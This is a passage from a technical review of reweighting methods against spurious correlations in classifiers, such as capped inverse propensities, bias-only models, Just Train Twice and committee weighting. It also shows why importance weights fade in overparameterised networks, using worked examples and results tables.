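When 0.5% of the training digits conflicted with the bias, capped weights cut the error rate on the digits from about 20% to 4.4%. The per-sample gradient method did slightly better at every level of bias, so inverse propensities have no special advantage here. When 5% conflicted, or 3,000 digits, ordinary training was already within two percentage points of every other method.

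Estimating the weights reduced accuracy only slightly on the digits. In the 0.5% setting, loss weighting reached 96.16% with weights computed from the true colours, only 0.6 points more than with estimated weights, and the two were practically equal in the 1% and 5% settings. On the corrupted photographs, estimated weights reached 45.8%, while weights computed from the true type of corruption reached only 36.5%. This would be hard to explain if the estimates were useful only as approximations of the propensity. Annealing may account for part of the gap, and the bias-only model may also have given extra weight to photographs that were useful for other reasons.

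Scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same method and the same share of conflicting digits. These are the published results for 0.5%, including those of Lee and colleagues, whose work on the bias-only model comes up below:

| Paper | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | 35.3 | 63.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | 34.8 | 63.6 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 60.9 | 91.4 |
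| Do and colleagues | 80.2 | 93.4 |

The first two used a fully connected network and the others a convolutional one, which is better suited to recognising shapes. In Do and colleagues' set-up, an ordinary convolutional network already classified four fifths of the test digits correctly, so it relied much less on colour. Ahn and colleagues also randomly varied the colours of the training images. Do and colleagues did not, because this can weaken a colour shortcut even without reweighting.

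They also traced some of the low scores for Learning from Failure to a technical fault. When the bias-only network lacked batch normalisation, which keeps the signals between layers on a stable scale, its loss sometimes jumped into the hundreds for both aligned and conflicting digits and never came back down. Aligned digits then looked as difficult as conflicting ones and got weights near 1.

### When to stop the bias-only model

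The bias-only model is supposed to estimate p(y|b), but it receives the whole image x. Given enough training and capacity, it will estimate p(y|x) instead. If every digit is legible and correctly labelled, the image determines the label, so p(y|x) = 1 for the label that the image actually has. The weight then becomes

1/p(y|x) = 1

for aligned and conflicting digits alike, and training the main model with these weights is just ordinary training. Generalised cross-entropy delays this but doesn't prevent it, since its minimum is also at p = 1. The correction disappears well before the bias-only model is perfect. Once it gives a conflicting digit's label a probability of 0.5, that digit has a weight of only 2.

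Do and colleagues' experiments follow this pattern. With 1% conflicting digits and a cap of 100, they trained the bias-only model for 2 to 80 epochs. The main model got more conflicting test digits right when this training was shorter, though they warn that fewer than 10 epochs may be too few. The estimates go wrong sooner when the bias is milder, because the bias-only model has more counterexamples to learn from. With 5% conflicting digits, one or two epochs worked best and ten were too many. By then the bias-only model classified about 90% of the test digits correctly, which it could not have done from colour.

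Learning from Failure has the same weakness, and it has no separate stopping point because both networks train together. In Do and colleagues' runs on the digits, the weight of the conflicting images relative to the aligned ones rose, then fell as the bias-only model learned the conflicting digits too. The main model's accuracy on the conflicting digits rose and fell with this weight.

Stopping too early causes a different problem. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) point out in *Echoes* that aligned examples are so numerous that even a low error rate on them produces many false counterexamples. With 59,700 aligned digits and 300 conflicting ones, a bias-only model that fails on just 1% of the aligned digits gives large weights to 597 of them, about twice the number of real counterexamples. Most of the extra weight then goes to images that support the shortcut.

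The best number of epochs for training the bias-only model differs between datasets. On the corrupted photographs, with 0.5% of images conflicting with the bias, 100 to 160 epochs gave the best results, because the model had hardly begun to recognise the objects even by the end. Early stopping usually relies on a validation set, but as Hu and colleagues note, building one that shows when the model starts to fit the conflicting examples requires knowing which examples those are.

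### The cap decides the weight

Even a bias-only model that uses nothing but colour would not give correct propensities if it minimised generalised cross-entropy. The papers above don't derive this, but it follows from the formula. Suppose a share π_y of the images of some colour have label y. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability of each label equals π_y. Generalised cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to

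π_y^(1/(1−q)).

At q = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33. For two labels with shares of 80% and 20%, the best predictions are then about 99% and 1%, and the weight of the rarer label is 103 instead of 5. A conflicting digit should have a weight of about 1,800, but the formula gives about 70 billion. A briefly trained network won't reach that value, but its probabilities for conflicting digits will tend to be far too small. Xiong and colleagues found the same overconfidence so damaging in sentence pairs, but here the loss itself causes it.

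Nearly all conflicting digits are therefore likely to hit the cap, while the aligned ones keep weights near 1. Do and colleagues describe this as the ideal case. But the cap then sets the weight of nearly all the conflicting digits instead of limiting a few extreme values, so whoever chooses the cap is choosing the strength of the correction by hand.

Among caps from 50 to 1,000,000, tested on the version with 0.5% conflicting digits, a cap of 200 gave the highest accuracy on conflicting test digits. This is about the ratio of aligned to conflicting images. Accuracy on aligned digits fell steadily as the cap rose.

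The next calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how each cap affects the training data. It assumes 6,000 images of each colour, including 30 conflicting ones spread evenly over nine digits, and a bias-only model that gives every conflicting image a weight equal to the cap and every aligned image a weight of 1.

| Cap | Weight share of the digit that belongs to a colour | Share of each other digit | Effective sample size (of 60,000) |
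|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 99.5% | 0.06% | 60,000 |
| 50 | 80% | 2.2% | 6,900 |
| 200 | 50% | 5.6% | 1,190 |
| 1,800 | 10% | 10% | 370 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 10.9% | 310 |

A cap of 200 gives the aligned and conflicting groups equal weight, but full balance needs a cap of about 1,800. At 200, the digit that belongs to a colour still has nine times the weight of any other digit, so colour remains a useful clue. With only two labels, giving the groups equal weight would also make the labels uniform within each colour. At 10,000, the correlation reverses and a colour becomes evidence against its own digit.

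An incomplete correction may work best on the digits because their shapes are so clear. If the shape makes one digit thousands of times more likely than another, a factor of nine in favour of the wrong one rarely changes the answer. The lower cap also makes the effective sample size three times as large as it is at 1,800. A higher cap would multiply the damage from any aligned digits that the bias-only model got wrong. That damage may matter more than the size of the weights, since weights based on the true colours must have been near 1,800 for conflicting digits and still gave 96.16%.

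The steady loss of accuracy on aligned digits is expected as colour stops helping to classify them and finally counts against them. It barely affects the overall score, because only a tenth of the test digits are aligned. In an application where most new images resemble the training data, the same loss would matter far more.

With 1% and 5% conflicting digits, the best caps were 100 and 20, again close to the ratio of the two groups. Someone who doesn't know the bias is unlikely to know this ratio. The rule also fails on the corrupted photographs, where the best caps with 0.5% conflicting images were between 2,000 and 5,000. On Do and colleagues' account, this would be because the bias-only model is less perfect and gives some conflicting images fairly high probabilities. They acknowledge that both the cap and the training length are hard to set when the strength of the bias is unknown. Their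 evidence for the best values comes from test images without the bias, which a user who can't name the bias would not have.

### Keeping counterexamples away from the bias-only model

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, looked for the fault in the bias-only model's training data. A handful of counterexamples, they argue, acts as noise for a network that is trying to learn the shortcut. To test this, they used the true colours to remove some of the images from the bias-only model's training set, but left the main model's training set complete. They applied Learning from Failure with ordinary cross-entropy to digits of which 1% were conflicting:

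| Aligned digits kept | Conflicting digits kept | Main model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% |

The full training set had 491 conflicting digits among 55,000. Removing about 390 of them from the bias-only model's data raised the main model's accuracy by 23 points. But the bias-only model also needs many aligned digits, and removing four fifths of those eliminated most of the gain.

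Without colour labels, Lee and colleagues have to guess which images to remove. They train five networks from different random starting points for 1,000 steps each, compared with 50,000 for the main model. A network flags an image if it gives the image's label a probability below 0.99, and they remove any image that at least three of the five flag. They then train a new bias-only model on the remaining images. After training, this model assigns a loss to every image, including the removed ones, so that the main model can give the counterexamples large weights.

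On the digits, the vote kept 99.96% of the aligned images and 1.4% of the conflicting ones, or about seven images. A single network kept only 84% of the aligned images on average, and this share varied by about 11 points between runs. With the vote, Learning from Failure improved from 76.8% to 81.2% at 1% conflicting digits, and from 63.6% to 69.7% at 0.5%. Training the original method for 5,000 extra steps, to match the computation used by the five small networks, did not produce a similar gain. At 5% conflicting digits, the vote added only 0.4 points.

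A stricter vote removed every conflicting digit but also about 3% of the aligned ones, and accuracy was slightly lower, at 80.5%. The vote worked less well on photographs of people's actions, where the bias feature is the usual setting of each action, and it failed to remove about half of the counterexamples. Colour is a single, obvious feature that five networks can hardly miss, whereas a setting consists of many details.

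Hu and colleagues gradually remove counterexamples from the bias-only model's training. After each epoch, they reduce the weights of the examples the model gets wrong, so training increasingly favours easy examples. They train the main model with the inverse of the resulting weights. They reduce weights only in classes with a low error rate, to avoid discarding examples of a class the bias-only model has not learned yet.

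*Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) keeps all the examples but destroys the genuine feature in the images given to the bias-only model. For digits, this could mean scrambling the shape and leaving the colour. The approach requires knowing which feature the model should use, which is often easier to specify than what it should ignore. It should also make the length of training less critical, since the bias-only model can't learn shapes that have been destroyed. It would not help if the destruction also removed the bias feature, or if the network memorised individual images.

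### Wrong labels look like counterexamples

All these methods treat an example as a counterexample when the network gives its label a low probability, but wrong labels get low probabilities too. Before anyone used generalised cross-entropy against bias, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) proposed it as a remedy for wrong labels in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. It gives less weight to labels that disagree with the network's predictions, because many of those labels are mistakes.

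Do and colleagues' method gives the largest weights to the same examples that Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a network to neglect. If 1% of 60,000 labels were wrong, there would be 600 mislabelled images alongside the 300 conflicting ones. If all of them were weighted at the cap, two thirds of the extra weight would go to images with wrong labels. Ahn and colleagues explicitly assume a dataset without mislabelled images. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 95.1% accuracy on the worst-scoring group of coloured digits with only 1% conflicting examples, but it removed the label noise from the whole dataset for that experiment. Filtering the bias-only model's data doesn't solve the problem either, because a vote among five networks will flag mislabelled digits along with the conflicting ones, and both will then get large weights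 when the main model is trained.

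## Hair colour and gender in face images: when weighting is worse than doing nothing

All three weighting methods that Do and colleagues compared beat ordinary training on the coloured digits at every strength of bias, but on photographs of faces, two of the three sometimes did worse.

The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes. The model has to decide whether a person is blond, and the bias feature is gender, which CelebA records as male or female. Do and colleagues drew subsets in which nearly all the blond people are women and nearly all the others are men. The bias-conflicting images are therefore those of blond men and of women with other hair colours. They make up 200 of the 39,998 images in the 0.5% version, 400 of 39,998 in the 1% version, and 1,000 of 19,998 in the 5% version.

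The second dataset, BAR, contains photographs of six actions, such as climbing and diving. Its bias feature is the place, since climbers usually appear on rocky mountains and divers under water. These are the results (accuracy in %, with the spread between runs):

| Method | Faces, 0.5% | Faces, 1% | Faces, 5% | Actions (BAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.43 ± 0.42 | 80.58 ± 0.41 | 86.35 ± 0.33 | 68.45 ± 0.32 |
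| Learning from Failure | 77.81 ± 1.01 | 85.54 ± 1.27 | 80.22 ± 1.58 | 62.09 ± 0.21 |
| Per-sample gradient | 78.07 ± 2.18 | 79.26 ± 0.88 | 83.47 ± 0.95 | 70.49 ± 0.65 |
| Capped 1/p weights | 87.54 ± 0.32 | 86.38 ± 0.37 | 87.43 ± 0.34 | 71.24 ± 0.53 |

With 5% conflicting images, Learning from Failure scored six points below ordinary training and the per-sample gradient method three points below. Capped weights beat ordinary training by only one point. They reached about 87% in all three versions, while ordinary training improved from 77% to 86% as the number of conflicting images rose from 200 to 1,000. A milder bias leaves less to gain from weighting, so the harm from errors in the weights can more easily exceed the benefit.

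Weighted sampling may explain part of the per-sample gradient method's poor performance. On the 0.5% version, weighted sampling did eight points worse than loss weighting, even with the true gender labels.

The comparison also favours capped weights, because Do and colleagues tuned the learning rates of the two competing methods but left most of their other settings at the original papers' defaults. They suspect both methods are sensitive to these settings on faces, because the results varied so much between runs.

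BAR is an odd test for any weighting method. *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) explains that its original training set contains only bias-aligned photographs and its test set only bias-conflicting ones. Positivity therefore fails completely, and there are no counterexamples to upweight. Weights can still favour photographs with a less typical setting, such as one of a diver falling from a platform instead of swimming under water. Capped weights gained 2.8 points, but that is only about 18 of the 654 test photographs.

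Kim and colleagues changed BAR so that 1% of the training photographs were conflicting. In their comparison, Learning from Failure scored 48.2%, 13 points more than ordinary training at 35.3%. The same method lost six points against Do and colleagues' much stronger baseline.

### Errors that are not counterexamples

A bias-only model misclassifies counterexamples, but also images that are blurred, unusual or wrongly labelled. A method that derives weights from the model's errors will upweight all of these images.

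This is easiest to see in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which uses only a model's errors. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which each of these examples appears λ times and every other example once. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues used the full CelebA dataset, where the bias differs from that in Do and colleagues' subsets. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training images, but women with other hair colours are common. The first model misclassified 94.7% of the blond men, yet they made up only 9.4% of its errors. Their figures for the other groups imply that about three quarters of the errors were blond women, who fit the shortcut.

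Upweighting blond women is partly justified, because only about 15% of the people in the dataset are blond and, by the same calculation, only about a quarter of the women. The inverse propensity of a blond woman is therefore about 4, compared with about 50 for a blond man. Just Train Twice gives both the same weight if the first model misclassifies them.

An experiment on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with the background as the bias feature, shows that such examples can be useful. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list of errors lowered worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and bias feature, from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues instead replaced every example on the list with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0%. It evidently mattered which groups got the extra weight, but not whether it went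 to the difficult images within each group.

Finding the right groups was harder in text. In MultiNLI, the worst group consists of neutral pairs with a negation word in the second sentence. This group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the errors, so almost all the extra weight went to other groups. Just Train Twice still raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, but average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%.

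The mixture is worst when counterexamples are rare. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) describes a method that looks for counterexamples much as one would look for mislabelled images. On the corrupted photographs, 96.6% of the images the method selected were true counterexamples when counterexamples made up 5% of the training set, but this fell to 68.2% when they made up 1% and 45.6% when they made up 0.5%.

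### Wrong labels

Difficult images with correct labels may do little harm, but a wrong label teaches the model the opposite of what it should learn. The following example is not from any of these papers. Suppose that among 40,000 faces, 0.5% conflict with the bias and another 1% have a wrong label, and that both groups get a weight of 200:

| Images | Number | Weight | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
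| Conflicting, correctly labelled | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 25% |
| Wrongly labelled | 400 | 200 | 80,000 | 50% |
| All others | 39,400 | 1 | 39,400 | 25% |

Half of the total weight falls on mislabelled images. Nearly all of these show people who fit the bias, so about 200 show blond women labelled "not blond". Together these 200 images have a weight of 40,000, twice that of the roughly 19,700 correctly labelled images of blond women. A model that fitted the weighted data would therefore classify blond women as not blond, a mistake it would not make with ordinary training.

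Knowing everyone's gender would not solve the problem. Blond women mislabelled as "not blond" make that label look more common among women than it should be, so its exact inverse propensity, computed from the given labels, is about 67 instead of 200. Even then, two fifths of the total weight on blond women would go to images with the wrong label.

Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, measured the effect by replacing some of the training labels with random ones. The faces in their experiment come from another dataset, BFFHQ, in which age and gender are correlated. The last column is their own method (accuracy in %):

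| Training data | Labels replaced | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Ahn and Yun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 1% conflicting | 10% | 39.2 | 29.9 | 63.2 | 91.8 |
| Coloured digits, 5% conflicting | 50% | 70.1 | 58.0 | 77.2 | 94.6 |
| Corrupted photographs, 1% conflicting | 10% | 25.4 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 26.1 |
| Corrupted photographs, 5% conflicting | 50% | 31.9 | 29.7 | 24.5 | 35.3 |
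| Actions (BAR) | 10% | 54.4 | 53.6 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Faces (BFFHQ) | 10% | 71.4 | 54.4 | 70.2 | 75.2 |

Learning from Failure scored below ordinary training on every dataset. It did worst on the faces, where it lost 17 points and was close to guessing. With two classes, a random label is right half the time, so only about 5% of the labels on the faces were wrong. Just Train Twice did better on the digits but not on the corrupted photographs. Ahn and Yun chose the settings on held-out training data, which had the same bias and the same wrong labels, so poor settings may explain some of the losses.

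Cleaning the labels first does not work either. Ahn and Yun tried several methods for removing wrong labels, but these methods also flag difficult examples. They discarded nearly all of about 5,000 wrong labels, along with valuable counterexamples. The same methods removed the wrong labels and kept the counterexamples when Ahn and Yun used their knowledge of the bias to multiply the counterexamples' loss by 50. They concluded that bias should be corrected before the labels are cleaned, and that the correction should not use the labels.

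Their method therefore replaces the probability of the given label with the entropy of the bias-only model's prediction,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c, summing over all classes c.

Ahn and Yun draw training examples with probability proportional to the entropy of a bias-only model's prediction. Entropy is low when the model gives most of the probability to one class and high when it spreads probability across several. They first train the bias-only model on examples with low loss, which are mostly aligned and correctly labelled. The model then makes a confident prediction from the colour of a mislabelled aligned digit, so the entropy is low whatever the label. A conflicting digit has the colour of one digit and the shape of another, so its entropy is high. They train the main model with generalised cross-entropy, which gives less weight to the remaining wrong labels.

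This works only because the bias-only model is imperfect. If it used only colour, every digit of a given colour would get the same prediction and the same entropy, as happened with the confidence-based weights for planted digits. The model has to use shape enough for its predictions to become uncertain. It clearly did on the digits, but on the corrupted photographs with 1% conflicting images, the gain over ordinary training was only 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

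### From one bias-only model to forty

Even with clean labels, the errors of a single bias-only model depend partly on chance. Kim and colleagues trained such models on CelebA and measured the share of blond men among the misclassified images. The share changed a lot with the learning rate. Even at a fixed rate, it varied by up to four percentage points between random starting points, which is a lot given that the share was only 9.4% in Just Train Twice. Models with different starting points also differed in which blond men they classified correctly.

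Lee and colleagues had used a vote among five networks to filter the bias-only model's training data. Kim and colleagues use a larger committee to compute the weights themselves:

1. Train a network on the images without any labels and freeze it. Its features cannot pick up the correlation between label and gender directly, because it never receives the labels.
2. Add 40 small classifiers on top, each trained on its own random subset of 300 images. On average, such a subset contains fewer than three blond men, so most of the classifiers learn the shortcut.
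3. Give each image the weight 1/(c + 0.02), where c is the share of the committee that classifies it correctly.
4. Train the main classifier with these weights, and train the committee partly on the main classifier's predictions. As the main classifier masters some of the counterexamples, so does the committee, and the weight moves to the ones that are still difficult.

The third step weights each image by a smoothed inverse propensity, where the propensity is the share of the committee's 40 classifiers that get the image right. An image gets a weight of 50 if no classifier is right, 22 if one is, 14 if two are, and about 1 if all are. This gives finer distinctions than a list of one model's errors, which can only separate the images that model got right from those it got wrong.

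Ordinary training on the frozen features gave a worst-group accuracy of 38.5% on CelebA. Giving a weight of 50 to the examples that a single bias-only model misclassified raised it to 64.1%. Using the committee instead raised it to 81.3%, and adding the exchange in the fourth step raised it to 85.5%. Switching from one model to the committee also changed the weight formula, so the 17-point gain does not come entirely from the number of models. But when Kim and colleagues varied only the committee's size, accuracy was lowest with one classifier and rose as they added more, up to about 40 classifiers.

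The committee contributed less on BAR, where the frozen features alone gave 60.9% and the full method gave 62.0%. Ordinary training of the whole network gave 35.3%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that results on CelebA still fluctuate noticeably because each classifier's subset is random.

*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) shows how the instability can affect the main model. On a medical dataset with 99% aligned images, the paper reports that Learning from Failure's accuracy varied between runs by 11 points on aligned images and 9 points on conflicting ones, while the average of the two varied by only 1.3 points. Runs that did better on one group must therefore have done worse on the other, so the strength of the correction differed from run to run. The paper's own method, which also uses a group of biased classifiers, had a higher average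 (78.2% compared with 70.9%) and varied by about 5 or 6 points on each group.

A committee averages out random errors but not shared ones. If an image of a blond woman is mislabelled "not blond", nearly all 40 classifiers will predict "blond", and the image will get almost the maximum weight.

### Choosing settings without bias labels

The methods in this section need no bias labels to train the main model, but somebody has to choose the length of training, the size of the weights and other settings. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with gender labels. They then repeated the choice by average accuracy, which requires no such labels. This is how worst-group accuracy on the test set changed (in %):

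| Method | Waterbirds: tuned by worst group | Waterbirds: tuned by average | CelebA: tuned by worst group | CelebA: tuned by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | – | 47.2 | – |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

Without group labels for tuning, both methods did worse than ordinary training on both datasets. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Liu and colleagues did use group labels to tune ordinary training. Still, the choice of settings alone roughly halved Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Average accuracy on biased data favours settings that leave the bias in place, as it did with held-out questions from VQA-CP.

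Just Train Twice doesn't need many validation labels. When Liu and colleagues cut the CelebA validation set to a twentieth of its size (993 images), the method still reached 82.2% accuracy. If blond men are as rare in that subset as in the training data, model selection relied on about nine of them. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the validation set (119 images) was enough, but accuracy fell to 76.0% with a twentieth.

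Knowing which attribute to label is therefore a bigger obstacle than doing the labelling. To label even 993 images by gender, someone must already suspect that gender is the problem, and could then also estimate the propensities from a labelled sample. Liu and colleagues describe removing this dependence as an important task for future research.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, list worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and mark which methods use group labels. Just Train Twice scores 86.0% and Learning from Failure 75.2%, both with group labels for validation. EIIL and GEORGE, which use no group labels, score 77.2% and 76.2%. Ordinary training that gives the two kinds of bird equal weight scores 81.2%, higher than three of these four. The other four figures come from earlier papers, so differences in training may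 explain part of the gap, but a correction for bias should at least beat this baseline.

### Resampling and selecting examples

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, start from the question of how large the weights should be. They want the main model to do equally well on aligned and conflicting examples, so they minimise whichever of the two groups' average losses is larger. As long as the conflicting group has the larger loss, this objective equals

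(1/n) × Σ loss × P(conflicting | example)/P(conflicting).

The first probability is unknown, so they substitute the familiar 1 − p and draw training examples in proportion to it.

If the bias-only model identified the groups perfectly, this formula would give every aligned example a weight of zero, and the main model would train only on counterexamples. The same overcorrection ruined BERT's accuracy on SNLI. Training only on counterexamples is appropriate only while the model still does worse on the conflicting group. Han and colleagues ensure that this condition holds at the start by initialising the main model from the trained bias-only model, but they compute the sampling probabilities only once, before training the main model.

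This starting point mattered more than the weights. On BFFHQ, ordinary training classified 55.9% of the conflicting faces correctly. The new sampling probabilities gave 55.6% when the main model started in the usual way, even with generalised cross-entropy for the bias-only model and random changes to the images. Adding the biased starting point raised accuracy to 76.8%. On digits with 0.5% conflicting images, it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 97.5%.

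On the full CelebA dataset, Han and colleagues report that their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.7%. The per-sample gradient method scored 88.8% on worst-group accuracy in the same comparison, although it had done worse than ordinary training on two of Do and colleagues' subsets. On BAR, Han and colleagues' method gained three points, but its results varied by just as much between runs. They acknowledge that the method's success depends on how well the bias-only model captures the bias.

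Fazla and Hashemi try to separate two reasons why an example may be difficult. An image of a waterbird can be hard to classify because its background is misleading or because the bird itself is hard to recognise, and a single loss mixes the two. Their method trains two networks. The first is a bias-only model, trained with more weight on low-loss examples after each epoch. The second is trained through a product of experts with the first, so it should learn mainly from the bird. Each image gets two scores, one for its average loss during the training of each network.

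They use the scores to select 10% of the training set. Images with a misleading background come first, and the remaining places go to aligned images with a range of scores from the second network. An ordinary model trained on this selection reached these worst-group accuracies (in %):

| Dataset | Ordinary training, balanced classes | Last layer retrained | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
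| Coloured digits | 56.6 | 74.2 | 83.4 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| UrbanCars | 66.0 | 77.5 | 84.3 |

Fazla and Hashemi used no group labels, even for validation, and their results are among the strongest under that condition. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. They did not test CelebA.

To check the scores, they trained another model on birds cut out from their backgrounds. For the 100 images that were hardest for the second network, the scores closely matched this model's losses, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match). In principle, the second score could also help with wrong labels, since a mislabelled bird should be difficult with or without its background. But the selection doesn't use the score that way. It picks at random among the images with a high first score, which would include many mislabelled ones.

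### Reusing an ordinary model

The middle column of the table shows a different approach, last-layer retraining. It starts with an ordinary model, keeps everything except the final classification layer, and retrains that layer on a small dataset in which all the groups are equally common. If the network has learned to recognise birds as well as backgrounds, the new layer only has to rely on the bird features. The balanced data require bias labels, but far fewer than a fully labelled training set.

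On Waterbirds, this worked as well as any method in Fazla and Hashemi's comparison and kept average accuracy at 96.7%. It did less well on the other datasets, perhaps because the ordinary network had not learned the genuine feature well enough. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the features and the final layer on separate parts of the data. The only extra setting is the share of the data used for each. Nguyen reports results that compare favourably with Just Train Twice, whether group labels are available for training or only for validation.

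De Moura Matos and colleagues go further and don't train any of the network's weights. They give each neuron and filter a switch and train only the switches, looking for a less biased network inside an ordinary one by turning some of them off. The training loss uses their group weights for aligned and conflicting examples, plus a penalty if a second classifier can recover the bias feature from the neurons and filters left on.

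On CelebA, this raised accuracy from 76.5% to about 90% and removed about two thirds of the network's parameters. Finding the switches requires the gender labels. In a version without them, De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a second model for one epoch and used its predictions as substitute bias labels, much as Just Train Twice uses its first model's errors. Accuracy was 87.5% when they used an unbiased validation set to choose which switches to keep, and 85.1% without one. Both figures are averages over the three best runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

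The group weights account for most of the improvement. On coloured digits with 99% aligned images, the ordinary model scored 88.9%. Training the switches without the weights or the penalty gave 91.9%. Adding only the weights gave 96.0%, adding only the penalty gave 91.1%, and adding both gave 96.1%, so the penalty's main effect was to make the network smaller.

Tuning also matters here. On a set of online comments where mentions of certain groups of people predict toxicity, choosing the switches with a validation set gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 67.9% when the search ran to the end and 59.6% for ordinary training.

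The approach also depends on there being a less biased network to find. On the corrupted photographs with 1% conflicting images, the reduced network averaged 23.1% accuracy, below the ordinary model's 26.9%, and its results varied by 11 points between runs. Training the remaining parameters further with the weighted loss raised accuracy to 42.4%.

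## Networks that fit every training example: weights that stop mattering

In the cases so far, weighting failed because the weights were wrong, the formula was unsuitable or there were too few counterexamples. Even exact weights can fail if the network is large enough to classify every training example correctly. Weights set how much each training error counts, which matters when a model has to make some errors, but such a network doesn't have to make any.

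Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 collection. They multiplied the loss of one class by a constant, testing 17 ratios from 256:1 in favour of dogs to 256:1 in favour of cats. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs and repeated each setting from nine random starting points. They measured how often the networks labelled images as dogs, using test photographs of cats and dogs, photographs of CIFAR-10's other eight classes, and random noise.

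The two classes were equally common, so there was no bias to correct, and the experiment tested only whether the weights changed anything. They had a strong effect early in training, but it faded, and by the end there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of "dog" answers. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different starting points. The 82% is slightly inflated because it uses a majority vote over the nine runs for each weighting, which removes some of the random variation.

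The effect of the weights also faded on text data. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MSRP), which served as an outside test for the Quora network. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilize, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels on the photographs, the effect of the weights still faded, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. They also removed part of one class and reduced the weight of the other by the same factor, as one would to correct an imbalance, but the networks still favoured the more common class. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the main experiment with cats and dogs and found the same fading.

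An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, preserved part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not, although people often use the two interchangeably. The weights still affected a residual network with batch normalisation after 1,000 epochs, but without batch normalisation it behaved like the ordinary network. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why batch normalisation made this difference.

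### Two animals on a line

A very small example shows why the weights fade. Suppose a model receives one measurement, the flatness of the shell, and has two training examples, a tortoise at −2 and a sea turtle at +2. Its score is a(x − c), where c is the position of the boundary and a is the steepness, or how quickly the model becomes confident on either side. For a correctly classified example, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), where the margin m is the size of the score. If the tortoise has weight w₁ and the turtle w₂, the total loss is about

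w₁e^(−a(2 + c)) + w₂e^(−a(2 − c)).

For a given steepness, this is lowest at

c = ln(w₁/w₂)/(2a).

If the tortoise has 256 times the weight of the turtle, the boundary is at 0.92 when a = 3, almost halfway to the turtle. It is at 0.28 when a = 10 and at 0.03 when a = 100.

The steepness a keeps growing during training because, once both animals are on the correct side, a larger a always reduces both losses. The boundary therefore moves towards 0, where it is as far as possible from the nearest example. This largest-margin boundary doesn't depend on the weights. Examples further away have even less influence. The loss of a second tortoise at −5 is smaller than that of the first by a factor of e^(3a), which eventually exceeds any fixed weight.

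*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter argument. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The copies are all at the same point, so the largest-margin boundary doesn't move.

### The theorem and its conditions

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general result for linear models. They assume that a linear boundary can separate the two classes, that every weight lies between 1/M and M for some fixed M, and that gradient descent takes sufficiently small steps of constant size on an exponential loss. After t steps, the distance between the direction of the model's parameters and the largest-margin direction is at most a constant times

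(log n + D + M)/(γ log t),

where n is the number of examples and γ is the largest possible margin. D measures how much the weights differ from the importance of each example in determining the largest-margin boundary. Weights that emphasise the examples closest to this boundary make D smaller and can speed up training, but no bounded weights change where it ends.

Their result for neural networks needs more conditions:

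- The loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, as cross-entropy does.
- Multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.
- The output changes smoothly with the parameters.
- The network separates the training data at some point.

Xu and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the parameters and let its strength shrink to zero. As it shrinks, the margin of the best solution, measured after scaling the parameters to length 1, approaches the largest margin the network can achieve. This holds for any bounded weights on the training examples.

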